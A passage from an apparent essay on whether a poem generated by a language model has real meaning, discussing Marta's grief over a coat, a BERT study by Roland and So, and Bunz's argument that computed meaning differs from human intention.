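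BERT is a small model from 2018 that fills in blanks, so the figures may not apply to the model Marta used. Roland and So's step from pronouns to persistent people is also an interpretation of their counts, and other critics could read them differently. But the experiment shows that what people chose to write affects the kind of speaker a model imitates. The "shape of going out" probably comes partly from many writers who knew what they meant by such phrases. But none of them meant anything about this coat, and a synthesis of their intentions is not itself an intention.

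The words of Marta's poem therefore have their ordinary meanings, and the poem supports her reading better than her brother's. But if a widower had written the last line, it would also be evidence that someone else had once stood in front of a coat like that and felt as she does. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, argues that the meaning a model calculates has a fundamentally different place in our world even when it looks the same. For Marta, the difference is that nobody was grieving when the line was written, and that would be true however good the model was.
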